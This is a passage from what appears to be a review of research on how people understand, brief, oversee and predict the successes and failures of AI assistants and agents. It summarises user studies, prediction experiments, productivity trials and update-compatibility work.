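The plugins in the hotel study are now out of date, and the question of where data go has become harder to answer. The question had already come up with voice assistants. Horstmann and colleagues (2023) explored how users picture the inside of such a device in *Alexa, What's Inside of You*, which Sanchez and colleagues cite. With a smart speaker, people mainly need to know what the microphone picks up and who receives the recording, but an agent that operates a web browser can access much more.

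*AgentTell* (2026) describes how a browser agent signs in to websites as the user when it needs to and keeps the same browser profile throughout a session. Information from one site stays in the agent's context when it moves to the next. In the paper's example, an agent comes across a list that names the user as minutes secretary. It must then register the user for an event on another website, which offers registration through several organisations, including the user's trade union. If the agent chooses the union, the event site can infer that the user belongs to it, even though the user had told the agent to protect their privacy.

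A user who thinks of the agent's work on each website as separate would miss this risk. They might correctly believe that the event site can't read their other accounts, but wrongly conclude that it can't find out what is in them. The interviews for *PrivWeb* (2025) examined beliefs about how data is collected, transmitted, shared and stored when an agent operates a screen. For browser agents, an interviewer should also ask what a website could learn from the agent's behaviour on it.

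### Handing a task to an agent for the first time

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, compared what companies promise about agents with what happened when people tried them. They reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents and sorted their advertised uses into three groups: orchestration (operating other software for the user), creation (producing documents such as slides) and insight (finding and analysing information). Of these products, 98 offered some form of information retrieval.

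The researchers then watched 31 people in the United States use two general-purpose agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. None had used an agent before, though 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily. Each participant had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from a set of three:

- Plan a three-day holiday, including flights, accommodation and activities.
- Make slides for a ten-minute talk on a topic of the participant's choice.
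- Decide how to spend 2,000 dollars on personal or professional development.

Participants generally managed both tasks and liked the agents. Their average usability ratings ranged from 69.2 out of 100 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making them with Manus. But Shome and colleagues had deliberately chosen simple tasks and checked beforehand that people could complete them, so the results don't show how newcomers would manage with a difficult job, or with one where a mistake loses them money or files.

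Even so, participants ran into five barriers.

| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Users' mental models don't match what agents can do | A participant thought they had to supply source material for slides, but the agent found it by itself |
| Agents expect trust that they haven't earned | A participant didn't want to give an agent their Google login |
| Agents don't adapt to how people like to work | Some users wanted to design each slide, while others wanted to leave it all to the agent |
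| Communicating with agents takes too much effort | A participant described the stream of progress messages as "non-stop spewing" |
| Agents don't recognise their own limits | Operator got stuck on slide-making websites and kept trying |

Only the first barrier directly concerns users' beliefs. The others are largely product problems that a better-informed user would still have faced. Reluctance to share a password may even reflect an accurate view of the risk.

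Participants couldn't tell how much an agent would do in response to a prompt, and they guessed both too little and too much. Some assumed it could handle only one step at a time, so they began by asking for only the first step. The agent treated that step as the whole task, which left them feeling trapped. Others wrote long, detailed prompts to keep the agent from going astray. Shome and colleagues call the resulting hesitation "prompt gambling". One participant was "kind of afraid" to ask a question because the agent took so long to answer.

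The participant who had expected to supply source material was pleasantly surprised. Another began to think of the agent less as a tool and more as an administrative assistant. Trial and error improved people's predictions, but Shome and colleagues found that what people learned remained incomplete and specific to the task.

Participants also misunderstood what the agent needed from them. Operator had no slide-making tool of its own, so it tried to use Google Slides and asked users to sign in through a button labelled "Take Over". Some mistook this request for access for a request to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "You're throwing the job back at me." They had overestimated what Operator could do by itself.

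This confusion affected how well users oversaw the agents. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, and many who used Operator didn't notice when it failed. It often froze without an error message, and users blamed incompatible websites, their computers' security settings or their own mistakes. Several kept rewriting their prompts as if the agent had misunderstood them, until the interviewer stepped in. "I didn't realize it was failing," one said. Knowing that an agent can freeze silently would have helped these users, though less than an error message.

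Users weren't always sure how to intervene. Two participants wanted a pause or stop button. Manus accepted new instructions while it was working and fitted them into its plan, but some participants missed the message inviting them to do this. Others feared that a new prompt would derail the agent or lose its progress. These participants underestimated how much they could steer it, so they may have watched it go wrong when one sentence would have corrected it.

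Unfamiliar methods also made the agents' work hard to judge. One participant lost confidence in the result after seeing Operator write web code to build slides, even though code is a good way to make them. The participant could see every step but didn't know which ones should cause concern.

OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent, and agents have become much more capable. Confusion about a particular button may have disappeared with the old interface, but uncertainty about how much to delegate is likely to last longer, because each new ability makes some of what users learned by trial and error outdated.

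### What users know and want to know about an agent's answers

Showing users an agent's steps doesn't necessarily correct their understanding of it. Brachman, Kunde and colleagues (2025), in *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, gave 24 people four information-seeking tasks with an agentic chatbot called Gent. Participants could see what Gent did, its reasons and its sources. Most still thought of it mainly as a kind of search, and often had little idea how the language model or the software directing the model affected what Gent did.

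*Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a blog post about the study, reports that 17 of the 24 participants, who came from a large international technology company, talked about search, while nine mentioned ideas such as large language models. Some of the other 15 may have known about language models without mentioning them. Gent did search for information, so describing it as search was partly right, but this left out the step in which a model writes the reply, as did the database answer that many Americans chose in the Searchlight Institute's survey.

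The employees in Gent's study presumably knew more about technology than the average American, and they could see the agent's steps. Familiarity with search engines seems to shape people's expectations even when a better explanation is on the screen.

In *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind*, participants used the descriptions of Gent's actions to judge whether its answers were accurate, and the websites it drew on affected their confidence. They also relied on their own knowledge and on the length or style of the response, although longer answers aren't necessarily more accurate. They were highly confident in some incorrect responses.

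Links can mislead in the same way. *Where Information Comes From*, another report from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation's interviews, found that people took cited and linked sources as an assurance of accuracy. They tended to check an answer only when it contradicted what they already thought or when the stakes were high, so they would often not check a plausible false answer with a link beside it.

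*Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* reports that 16 of the 24 participants in the Gent study wanted more detail about how Gent reached its answers, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details that were available. The other five may have been in a hurry, may have expected the explanation to be hard to follow, or may have said they wanted more detail because that was an easy answer to give an interviewer. A product that puts its explanation on a separate page will miss some of the people who ask for one.

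### How experienced users brief an AI

People who work with agents regularly have had more chances to learn what to expect from them. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 16 engineers, researchers and designers at Google, all with extensive experience of AI tools such as coding agents. Each participant chose a project that would take a few months, such as designing a script-writing assistant or planning a major home renovation. They then spent 20 minutes writing instructions for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing them for an AI. About half wrote the human version first and the rest wrote the AI version first, so that practice would not favour either one.

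The instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague. Participants gave the colleague a goal and room to explore, which Petridis and colleagues compare to a compass. Participants constrained the AI more tightly, with templates, lists of deliverables and rules about when to stop. One participant told the AI to wait for her approval of the search criteria before starting a literature review. Another demanded a daily report on what it had learned and what it would do next.

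Several beliefs about AI lay behind these instructions:

- **Judgement.** Participants expected the AI to follow the letter of a request and miss its purpose. One feared that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated system that was hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that a simple one was enough.
- **Autonomy.** They thought that an AI facing an ambiguity would choose one direction and carry on, so they wrote in points at which it had to stop and ask.
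- **Knowledge.** They thought that it knew a great deal but might apply the wrong parts. Eight of the 16 told it which sources to use.
- **Capacity.** They assumed that it could read almost anything at little cost. One would give it every file he had ever written, and another worked on the assumption that "these agents are free and their time is free".

The belief about cost probably has more to do with Google than with AI because, as Petridis and colleagues point out, employees of a large technology company rarely see what the computing costs. Someone who pays for each task would soon learn otherwise. The belief about capacity is also risky, because agents can lose instructions in long sessions.

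Nobody gave the instructions to an AI, so the study can't show whether these beliefs were accurate or whether the longer version would have produced better work. Some participants may have written 171 unnecessary words because they underestimated the models, which at the time included Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. Asking people to write two versions may also have encouraged them to make the versions differ. Petridis and colleagues expect that the need for step-by-step instructions may decrease as AI gets better at inferring what people want.

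Still, both the experts and the newcomers thought the first prompt had to be right because they might not get a good chance to correct it. A designer at Google compared briefing an AI to sending commands to a Mars rover and then worrying, "what if I pushed the wrong button". The experts planned their oversight in advance, with stopping points meant to keep the agent from going ahead without asking, while the newcomers mostly discovered that they needed oversight once the agent was running. One newcomer was annoyed that an agent planning a trip had never asked how many beds they wanted or what view.

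Whether an agent really carries on without asking depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the features of agents on the market, found that ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive operations, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, went ahead on its own once the user started it. The experts' expectation therefore fits Comet better. But approval before sensitive operations is only part of what they wanted, since an agent that asks permission to submit a payment may still not ask which of two hotels the user meant.

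## Experiments on predicting when an assistant will succeed or fail

Prediction tests can check whether people's expectations of AI are accurate, which Petridis and colleagues did not do with the Google employees' expectations. Participants may predict the assistant's success from the task alone, like a user deciding whether to hand it over, or from the task and the assistant's answer, like a user deciding whether to accept it. The researchers then score the predictions for bias, calibration and discrimination. Other experiments ask people afterwards how much an assistant helped them, and compare their estimates with measured times or scores.

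The best-known experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so the error rates are out of date. The findings about people may be less dated, but only new tests with people can confirm that.

### Judging an answer from its explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a chatbot's explanation whether its answer is right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Of these, 122 saw the models' ordinary explanations, and 179 saw explanations the researchers had altered.

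The researchers also recorded the model's confidence, which users don't normally see, so that they could compare it with people's. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and they treated the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". In the table, discrimination runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The scores for people come from those who saw the ordinary explanations.

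| Model and questions | Share of answers that were correct | Discrimination by the model's confidence | Discrimination by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities distinguished them much better, but the explanations did not convey these probabilities.

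People also overestimated all three models, with a calibration error of about 29 percentage points for GPT-3.5. Some of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, which made doubtful answers more common than in the full set. Even a participant who knew GPT-3.5's exact accuracy on the full set would probably have overestimated it here. But the choice of questions can't explain the poor discrimination, because a mixture of confident and doubtful answers should make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

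The altered explanations varied in certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and in length. Depending on the model, the long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, contained only the answer and a statement of certainty. People trusted an answer more when the explanation was worded with more certainty and when it was longer. But longer explanations did not help them spot mistakes, as their average discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest.

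The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as when "I am not sure" came with a low probability. Both calibration and discrimination improved in these cases. Because the cases were selected from existing data, the result doesn't show how people would respond to an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence.

Judging the model's accuracy better did not improve participants' own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct a mistake even if they suspected one. Outside the laboratory, a user who suspected a mistake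 could look up the answer.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Users can't test an assistant on everything, so they judge it from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people do this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

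With randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to change people's minds. They trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when this would happen. BERT predicted that people revise their beliefs 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People infer nothing about a model's arithmetic from a correct answer about a television sitcom. They infer little about its chemistry from a correct answer to a simple question about colour, but a wrong answer makes them doubt that it can do chemistry.

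Using one answer to predict another is a sensible way to judge people, because someone who can do advanced chemistry can usually name colours. It worked less well for the models of the time. Meta's Llama 2 calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of soccer players who swapped positions, then got an almost identical problem wrong. In both cases, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

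A model that can do more may therefore give a particular user worse results. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

performance in use = Σ *h*(*x*) × *t*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is the share of the user's questions that are question *x*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A better model raises *t*, but it may also change *h*, because people ask it different things.

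In one example, one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. The same user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem and assumes it can do all mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers are wrong. But the second model also does some calculus for them, so whether they are worse off with it depends on how much harm the wrong answers do.

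To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them, including GPT-4, on how well people's beliefs would match the model's answers. When expecting a right answer and doubting a wrong one counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When doubting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, but the highest score was only 0.392, so the eight models barely differed. The study also used BERT's predictions of what people would think. It is strong evidence that people generalise in consistent ways, but much weaker evidence that a more capable model is riskier for its users.

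### Errors where people expect success

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that can solve hard problems also get easy ones right, as many people would expect. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, such as putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order. In one study, people estimated how hard the tasks were, and the researchers used these estimates to make a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. In another, people judged whether the models' answers were correct.

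Models generally made more mistakes on tasks that people found harder, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to where models would fail. But models usually made some mistakes even on the easiest tasks. No LLaMA model answered even 60% of the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, although in science GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

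The newer models in each family were also less likely to avoid a question. Early models often produced text that was obviously not an answer, whereas later ones gave plausible wrong answers. Participants frequently accepted these, even on questions they recognised as hard. Zhou and colleagues found that both the models and the people checking them were reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Answers to both are easy to check. An anagram, for example, only requires comparing letters, whereas few people know the largest city within 98 km of Altea.

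Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or reason at length before answering, as many assistants now do. They give "Add 3913 and 92" as an example of a simple sum that models can get wrong, but an assistant that uses a calculator should have no trouble with it.

Mistakes in the tests also caused some apparent failures on easy questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected widely used sets of questions and found that wrong answer keys or badly written questions had caused most of the errors on most of the original sets. Almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every corrected set.

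By 2026, the best models made few mistakes on many exam-style questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions. Most of the remaining errors were on questions that involved scientific knowledge that changes over time or Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability given new evidence). On the hardest questions, models from different families chose the same wrong answers, so a user who checks one chatbot's answer with another may get the same mistake from both.

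Higher accuracy makes overestimation smaller but doesn't make errors easier to find. If an assistant is right 97% of the time, a user who believes every answer overestimates its accuracy by only three percentage points. But they will still accept every mistake, and may see too few to learn what the mistakes look like.

One success is also weak evidence that an assistant will succeed again. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared models' ordinary accuracy with their reliability over ten variants of a request. On instructions about word count, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 96.0% for accuracy and 88.0% for reliability. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 83.1% and 40.0%.

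If a model succeeds 96% of the time and its errors are random, it will get all ten variants right only about 66% of the time. GPT-5's better result suggests that its errors clustered on certain requests, which users could in principle learn to avoid.

Other failures are harder to anticipate. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each model three times. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. A user who tried such a model once could conclude that it works well or that it doesn't work at all, depending on the run.

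These newer studies tested the models but didn't ask people to forecast the results. They show that the correct forecasts have changed since Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but not whether users' expectations have changed accordingly.

### Patterns of error that people can learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between what an AI gets right and what it gets wrong its error boundary. The study found that how well people learn this boundary depends on how simple it is, whether the AI always or only sometimes errs on the wrong side of it, and how many features each case has. For example, users would quickly learn that an assistant can't read scanned documents, but they would take much longer to learn that it misreads one in five long contracts that contain tables.

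The team studied this with a game in which players decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes one version, in which Marvin is right 80% of the time. Players can accept its advice, which earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 if it is wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always gives the correct answer but earns nothing. Always accepting the advice therefore earns nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

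A typical rule is that Marvin is wrong about all blue squares. A player who has learned this uses the button for blue squares, accepts the advice on everything else, and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Players could work out such rules because the game showed them after every decision whether they had been right, whereas someone who accepts a chatbot's false answer may never find out that it was false.

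Gero and colleagues studied a word-guessing agent with a less obvious pattern. In their online game, 89 people guessed words from one-word hints given by WordBot, which didn't remember earlier rounds and rarely changed its hints after a wrong guess. They asked the players how they thought WordBot worked and compared winners with losers. On average, losers rated its memory of past games at 4.4 and winners at 3.6. For adjusting to guesses, the ratings were 4.6 and 3.9. Losers overestimated WordBot, while winners tended to be unsure or to doubt that it did these things.

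Better beliefs may have helped the winners, but losing may also have changed what people believed. In a smaller study by the same team, some players tried to justify hints that were plainly unhelpful. Someone who keeps losing might likewise assume the agent has a clever strategy they don't understand.

Even the winners don't seem to have noticed which subjects WordBot was bad at. About 35% of its hints about places were bad, compared with 11% of those about food. For "paris", for example, it offered "city", "usa" and "plant". Yet winners rated its knowledge of places at 4.2 and of food at 4.4, and losers rated both at 4.8. People who played ten rounds gave much the same answers as those who played five. Gero and colleagues suggest that players may have seen too little of WordBot to judge its knowledge.

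There is still little evidence about which AI error patterns people can learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors study of these patterns and team performance, notes that few researchers had compared them.

### When an update undoes what a user has learned

A user who has learned when an assistant fails can misjudge it after an update, even one that makes it more accurate overall. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor uses an AI that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor continues to trust its predictions for these patients, even though they are now its least accurate.

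The assembly-line game shows how much this can cost a player. Suppose an update raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The table gives the average earnings per object in different cases, calculated from the game's rewards. Before the update, a player who knew the rule about blue squares earned an average of 3.2 cents per object.

| Where Marvin errs after the update | What the player does | Average earnings (cents) |
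|---|---|---|
| Only on small blue squares | Still distrusts all blue squares | 3.2 |
| Only on small blue squares | Learns the new rule | 3.4 |
| Only on objects that aren't blue squares | Still distrusts all blue squares | 0.2 |
| Only on objects that aren't blue squares | Learns the new rule | 3.4 |
| Either | Accepts everything | 1.0 |

In the third row, Marvin is more accurate than before, but the player loses almost all their earnings. They would earn more if they had never learned anything about Marvin and simply accepted its advice.

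Real players had a similar problem, though the researchers' new error patterns may have been less extreme than this one. Players made 150 decisions, and the update came halfway through. When the update made Marvin more accurate but introduced new kinds of error, players scored lower than they would have with no update, because they had to learn its errors again. Players did better after an update that introduced no new errors.

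Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also makes. They trained simple prediction systems on 200 examples, then on 5,000. In one system for predicting deaths in hospital, overall performance improved but compatibility was only 40%. A developer can raise compatibility by penalising new errors during training, though too large a penalty somewhat reduces accuracy.

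Users of today's assistants have a harder job than Marvin's players because a new model may differ from the old one on thousands of kinds of task, and nobody tells users which of their old rules still apply.

### Judging how much the assistant helped

Users also form beliefs about how much time an assistant saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that tested these beliefs. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

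The programmers forecast that AI would cut task time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The programmers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how the two times compared for the same task. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Some also found that the work took less effort with AI, which may have made it seem faster.

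Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the slowdown would occur in other settings. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and had high standards. A beginner working on a small new program might well have worked faster with the same tools.

The slowdown result is also out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% for 47 new participants (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

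If the estimate for the returning programmers is about right, within a year their actual saving was close to the 20% that participants had wrongly reported in the first trial.

Programmers now report much larger gains. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate chart, and these raise the reported speedup more than the value of the work. The survey used a convenience sample, and only about 2% of those emailed responded.

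METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. These two cases show why researchers should look at people's work as well as ask about it, but they don't show that the typical respondent was wrong.

Programmers can also misjudge the overall benefit of AI assistance even when they are right about their own speed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes records from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains continued into May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster. A programmer who finishes a feature in half the time may not notice the hours a colleague spends checking it.

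People can overestimate their results as well as their speed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, in which people answered logic questions like those in the US law school admission test. In the first study, people using AI scored about 3 points above a normal baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points on average.

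*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found no evidence that AI saved people time or effort on simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming the colour that white and black make. Participants said they would use AI for 33% of all the tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easier versions, they predicted 20%, but the actual rate was 38%. They also overestimated how much they would gain from using AI.

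### When people overestimate and when they underestimate

People tend to overestimate an assistant on a task after seeing it succeed at one they consider similar or harder. They are more likely to underestimate it after seeing it fail at something easy, because failures change their expectations more than successes do.

Users are more likely to notice that they have overestimated an assistant than that they have underestimated it, because they keep giving it work and may see it fail. A user who decides that an assistant can't do spreadsheets stops giving it spreadsheets, and so never sees that a later version can. In Marvin's case, the player who continued to distrust all blue squares after the helpful update lost only 0.2 cents per object. The loss could be much greater with an assistant that is improving quickly, as METR reports for software tasks.

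Fluent answers make people more likely to overestimate an assistant. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that instant, polished answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially when they are new to a subject. Struggling through a problem gives people a sense of which steps were shaky, which they don't get from reading a chatbot's solution.

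People seem to judge their own answers better than they judge a chatbot's. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 learners in five groups, some of which had an AI assistant, rated their confidence in their answers on a six-question final test. Discrimination was 0.75 in the group without AI and 0.70 in the group with AI and no other support. Both are well above the roughly 0.6 that Steyvers and colleagues found when people judged a chatbot's ordinary answers, though the questions were different.

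The learners also underestimated their total scores, by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 questions depending on the group, whereas Fernandes and colleagues' participants overestimated theirs. Using AI therefore doesn't always make people overrate themselves. AI use may also affect bias and discrimination differently. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which AI tools reduced people's overconfidence but sometimes made their judgements of their own performance less precise.

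In the GPT-3.5 experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated on it than people who did not. Calibration error was about 29 points in both groups. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable had slightly higher discrimination, at 0.60 compared with 0.58, but the difference could be due to chance.

Economists and machine-learning experts predicted the result of Becker and colleagues' trial less accurately than the programmers who took part. The 34 economists expected AI to cut the programmers' time by 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts expected 38%. The programmers forecast 24%, perhaps because they knew how demanding their own projects were. Their speed did not obviously improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

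Knowing about past mistakes may be more useful than general experience. In METR's 2026 survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew that programmers in the earlier trial had misjudged their speed, and may have lowered their own estimates for that reason. METR leans towards this explanation, but its staff may also have lowered them too much, or AI may help less with the work they do.

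## Experiments that change users' beliefs and measure their oversight

People who know a lot about an AI assistant may catch more of its mistakes, but they may also be more careful or experienced than other users. Surveys and interviews can't separate these causes. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign users to learn different things about the assistant, then observe which mistakes each group misses. This makes experiments the most direct test of the claim that wrong beliefs weaken user oversight.

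A full test has to change a belief, confirm that it changed, and give participants work containing mistakes the researchers know about. It also has to count both the mistakes people catch and the good work they reject. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 20 of them flawed, and a user rejects 10 of the flawed ones and 8 of the good ones. After a stern warning, the user rejects 15 flawed suggestions and 40 good ones. The user now catches 75% of the mistakes, up from 50%, but also rejects 50% of the good suggestions, up from 10%.

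### Explaining how a writing assistant works

Rismani and colleagues came close to a full test. They asked 48 people to write a cover letter of about 300 words for a customer-service job at an invented company, in 15 to 20 minutes. When participants pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five continuations written by GPT-3.5. The software had the model rewrite two of every five suggestions to include one mistake, such as a misspelling or a verb that didn't agree with its subject. Participants could insert, edit or ignore a suggestion, and could type instructions to steer later ones.

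Beforehand, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that also covered how the assistant works. The longer video explained that a language model writes likely continuations, that the software filters them, and that both the letter and the instructions affect what the model writes. The researchers chose people who knew little about such tools, so that the videos would shape their beliefs.

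After watching the longer video, 79% of people knew that the software filters the model's suggestions before displaying them, compared with 21% of those who watched the short video. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions, how often they gave instructions, or how much of the letter they typed themselves (about 60% in both groups).

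The long-video group nevertheless left more errors in their letters. The researchers measured errors as the number of corrections per word suggested by Grammarly, a writing checker. Letters from the short-video group averaged 1.6 corrections per 100 words, or about five in a 300-word letter. The difference between the groups was *d* = 0.67, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If error rates varied equally in both groups, that is about two extra errors per letter.

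To find out why, the researchers examined which suggestions people had accepted. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the videos had no effect.

| Measure | Short video | Long video | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted suggestions that were flawed | 15% | 23% | 0.084 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.015 |

Both groups were screening the suggestions, since about 40% of those they accepted would have been flawed if they had chosen at random. The averages imply that people in the short-video group were about a quarter as likely to accept a flawed suggestion as a clean one, while those in the long-video group were a little under half as likely.

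All the participants had noticed that the assistant made mistakes. Some avoided the flawed suggestions, and others inserted them and fixed them afterwards. But they didn't always apply what they knew about these mistakes to a particular sentence.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have led people to trust the assistant too much by making it seem more competent. The long-video group rated the assistant as easier to use (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.9), but the difference didn't meet the stricter threshold the researchers used for testing several related questions. Alternatively, the long-video group may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its spelling. The researchers judged the two groups' letters to be about equally good apart from the errors.

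### How far to trust the result

With 24 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for *d* runs from 0.1 (negligible) to 1.25 (very large). The researchers also used a one-sided test, which is meant for a difference in the predicted direction, but they had predicted that the long-video group would make fewer errors, and it made more. A two-sided test gives a *p* of about 0.025, which is still significant at the usual 0.05 level.

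The researchers compared the groups on 16 measures of behaviour, writing and opinion. If the videos had no effect and the measures were independent, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one significant difference. The comparison of Grammarly corrections was planned, so it is more credible than the comparisons of accepted suggestions, which were exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons.

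A pilot study with eight people had the opposite result: 22% of the suggestions accepted by the short-video group were flawed, compared with 11% in the long-video group. Eight people are too few to show much, but the conflicting results are a reason to run a larger study before concluding that explanations do harm.

The short-video group also had a higher share of native English speakers (two-thirds, compared with 42% of the long-video group). Grammarly counts the mistakes people type as well as those they accept, so the long-video group might have had more corrections whichever video they saw. The researchers accounted for native language only when analysing accepted suggestions, and neither difference between the groups was then significant (*p* = 0.13 and 0.07).

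Even if the result is right, it may not apply to mistakes that people need knowledge of AI to recognise. A fluent writer can spot "the team are is ready" without knowing anything about language models. But knowing that a model can produce a reference without looking anything up helps people suspect that a neatly formatted one is invented. The experiment tested whether an explanation makes people more attentive, but not whether it helps them recognise a mistake they would otherwise have missed.

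The longer video may even have given people a reason to check less carefully, because it explained that the suggestions were likely continuations of the letter, which are usually grammatical. It didn't cover the extra step in which the software inserted mistakes. Current assistants rarely misspell words, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well people catch the subtler mistakes these assistants make.

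### When an explanation helps people steer

The music-recommender experiment by Kulesza and colleagues had a more encouraging result, though it measured something different. All 62 participants learned how to create and adjust a radio station, for example by setting it to favor or avoid certain kinds of music. About half also spent 15 minutes learning how the recommender chose songs, including how it determined which artists were similar.

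The researchers scored understanding with six questions:

score = Σ (correctness × confidence)

Correctness was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Confidence ran from 1 to 4, depending on how many of the four options the participant felt they could rule out. Total scores could therefore range from −24, for someone who was sure and wrong every time, to 24, for someone who was sure and right every time.

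The group that received the explanation scored higher both on the first day and five days later. The other group's scores didn't change significantly over five days of use, but their confidence that they understood the recommender rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7.

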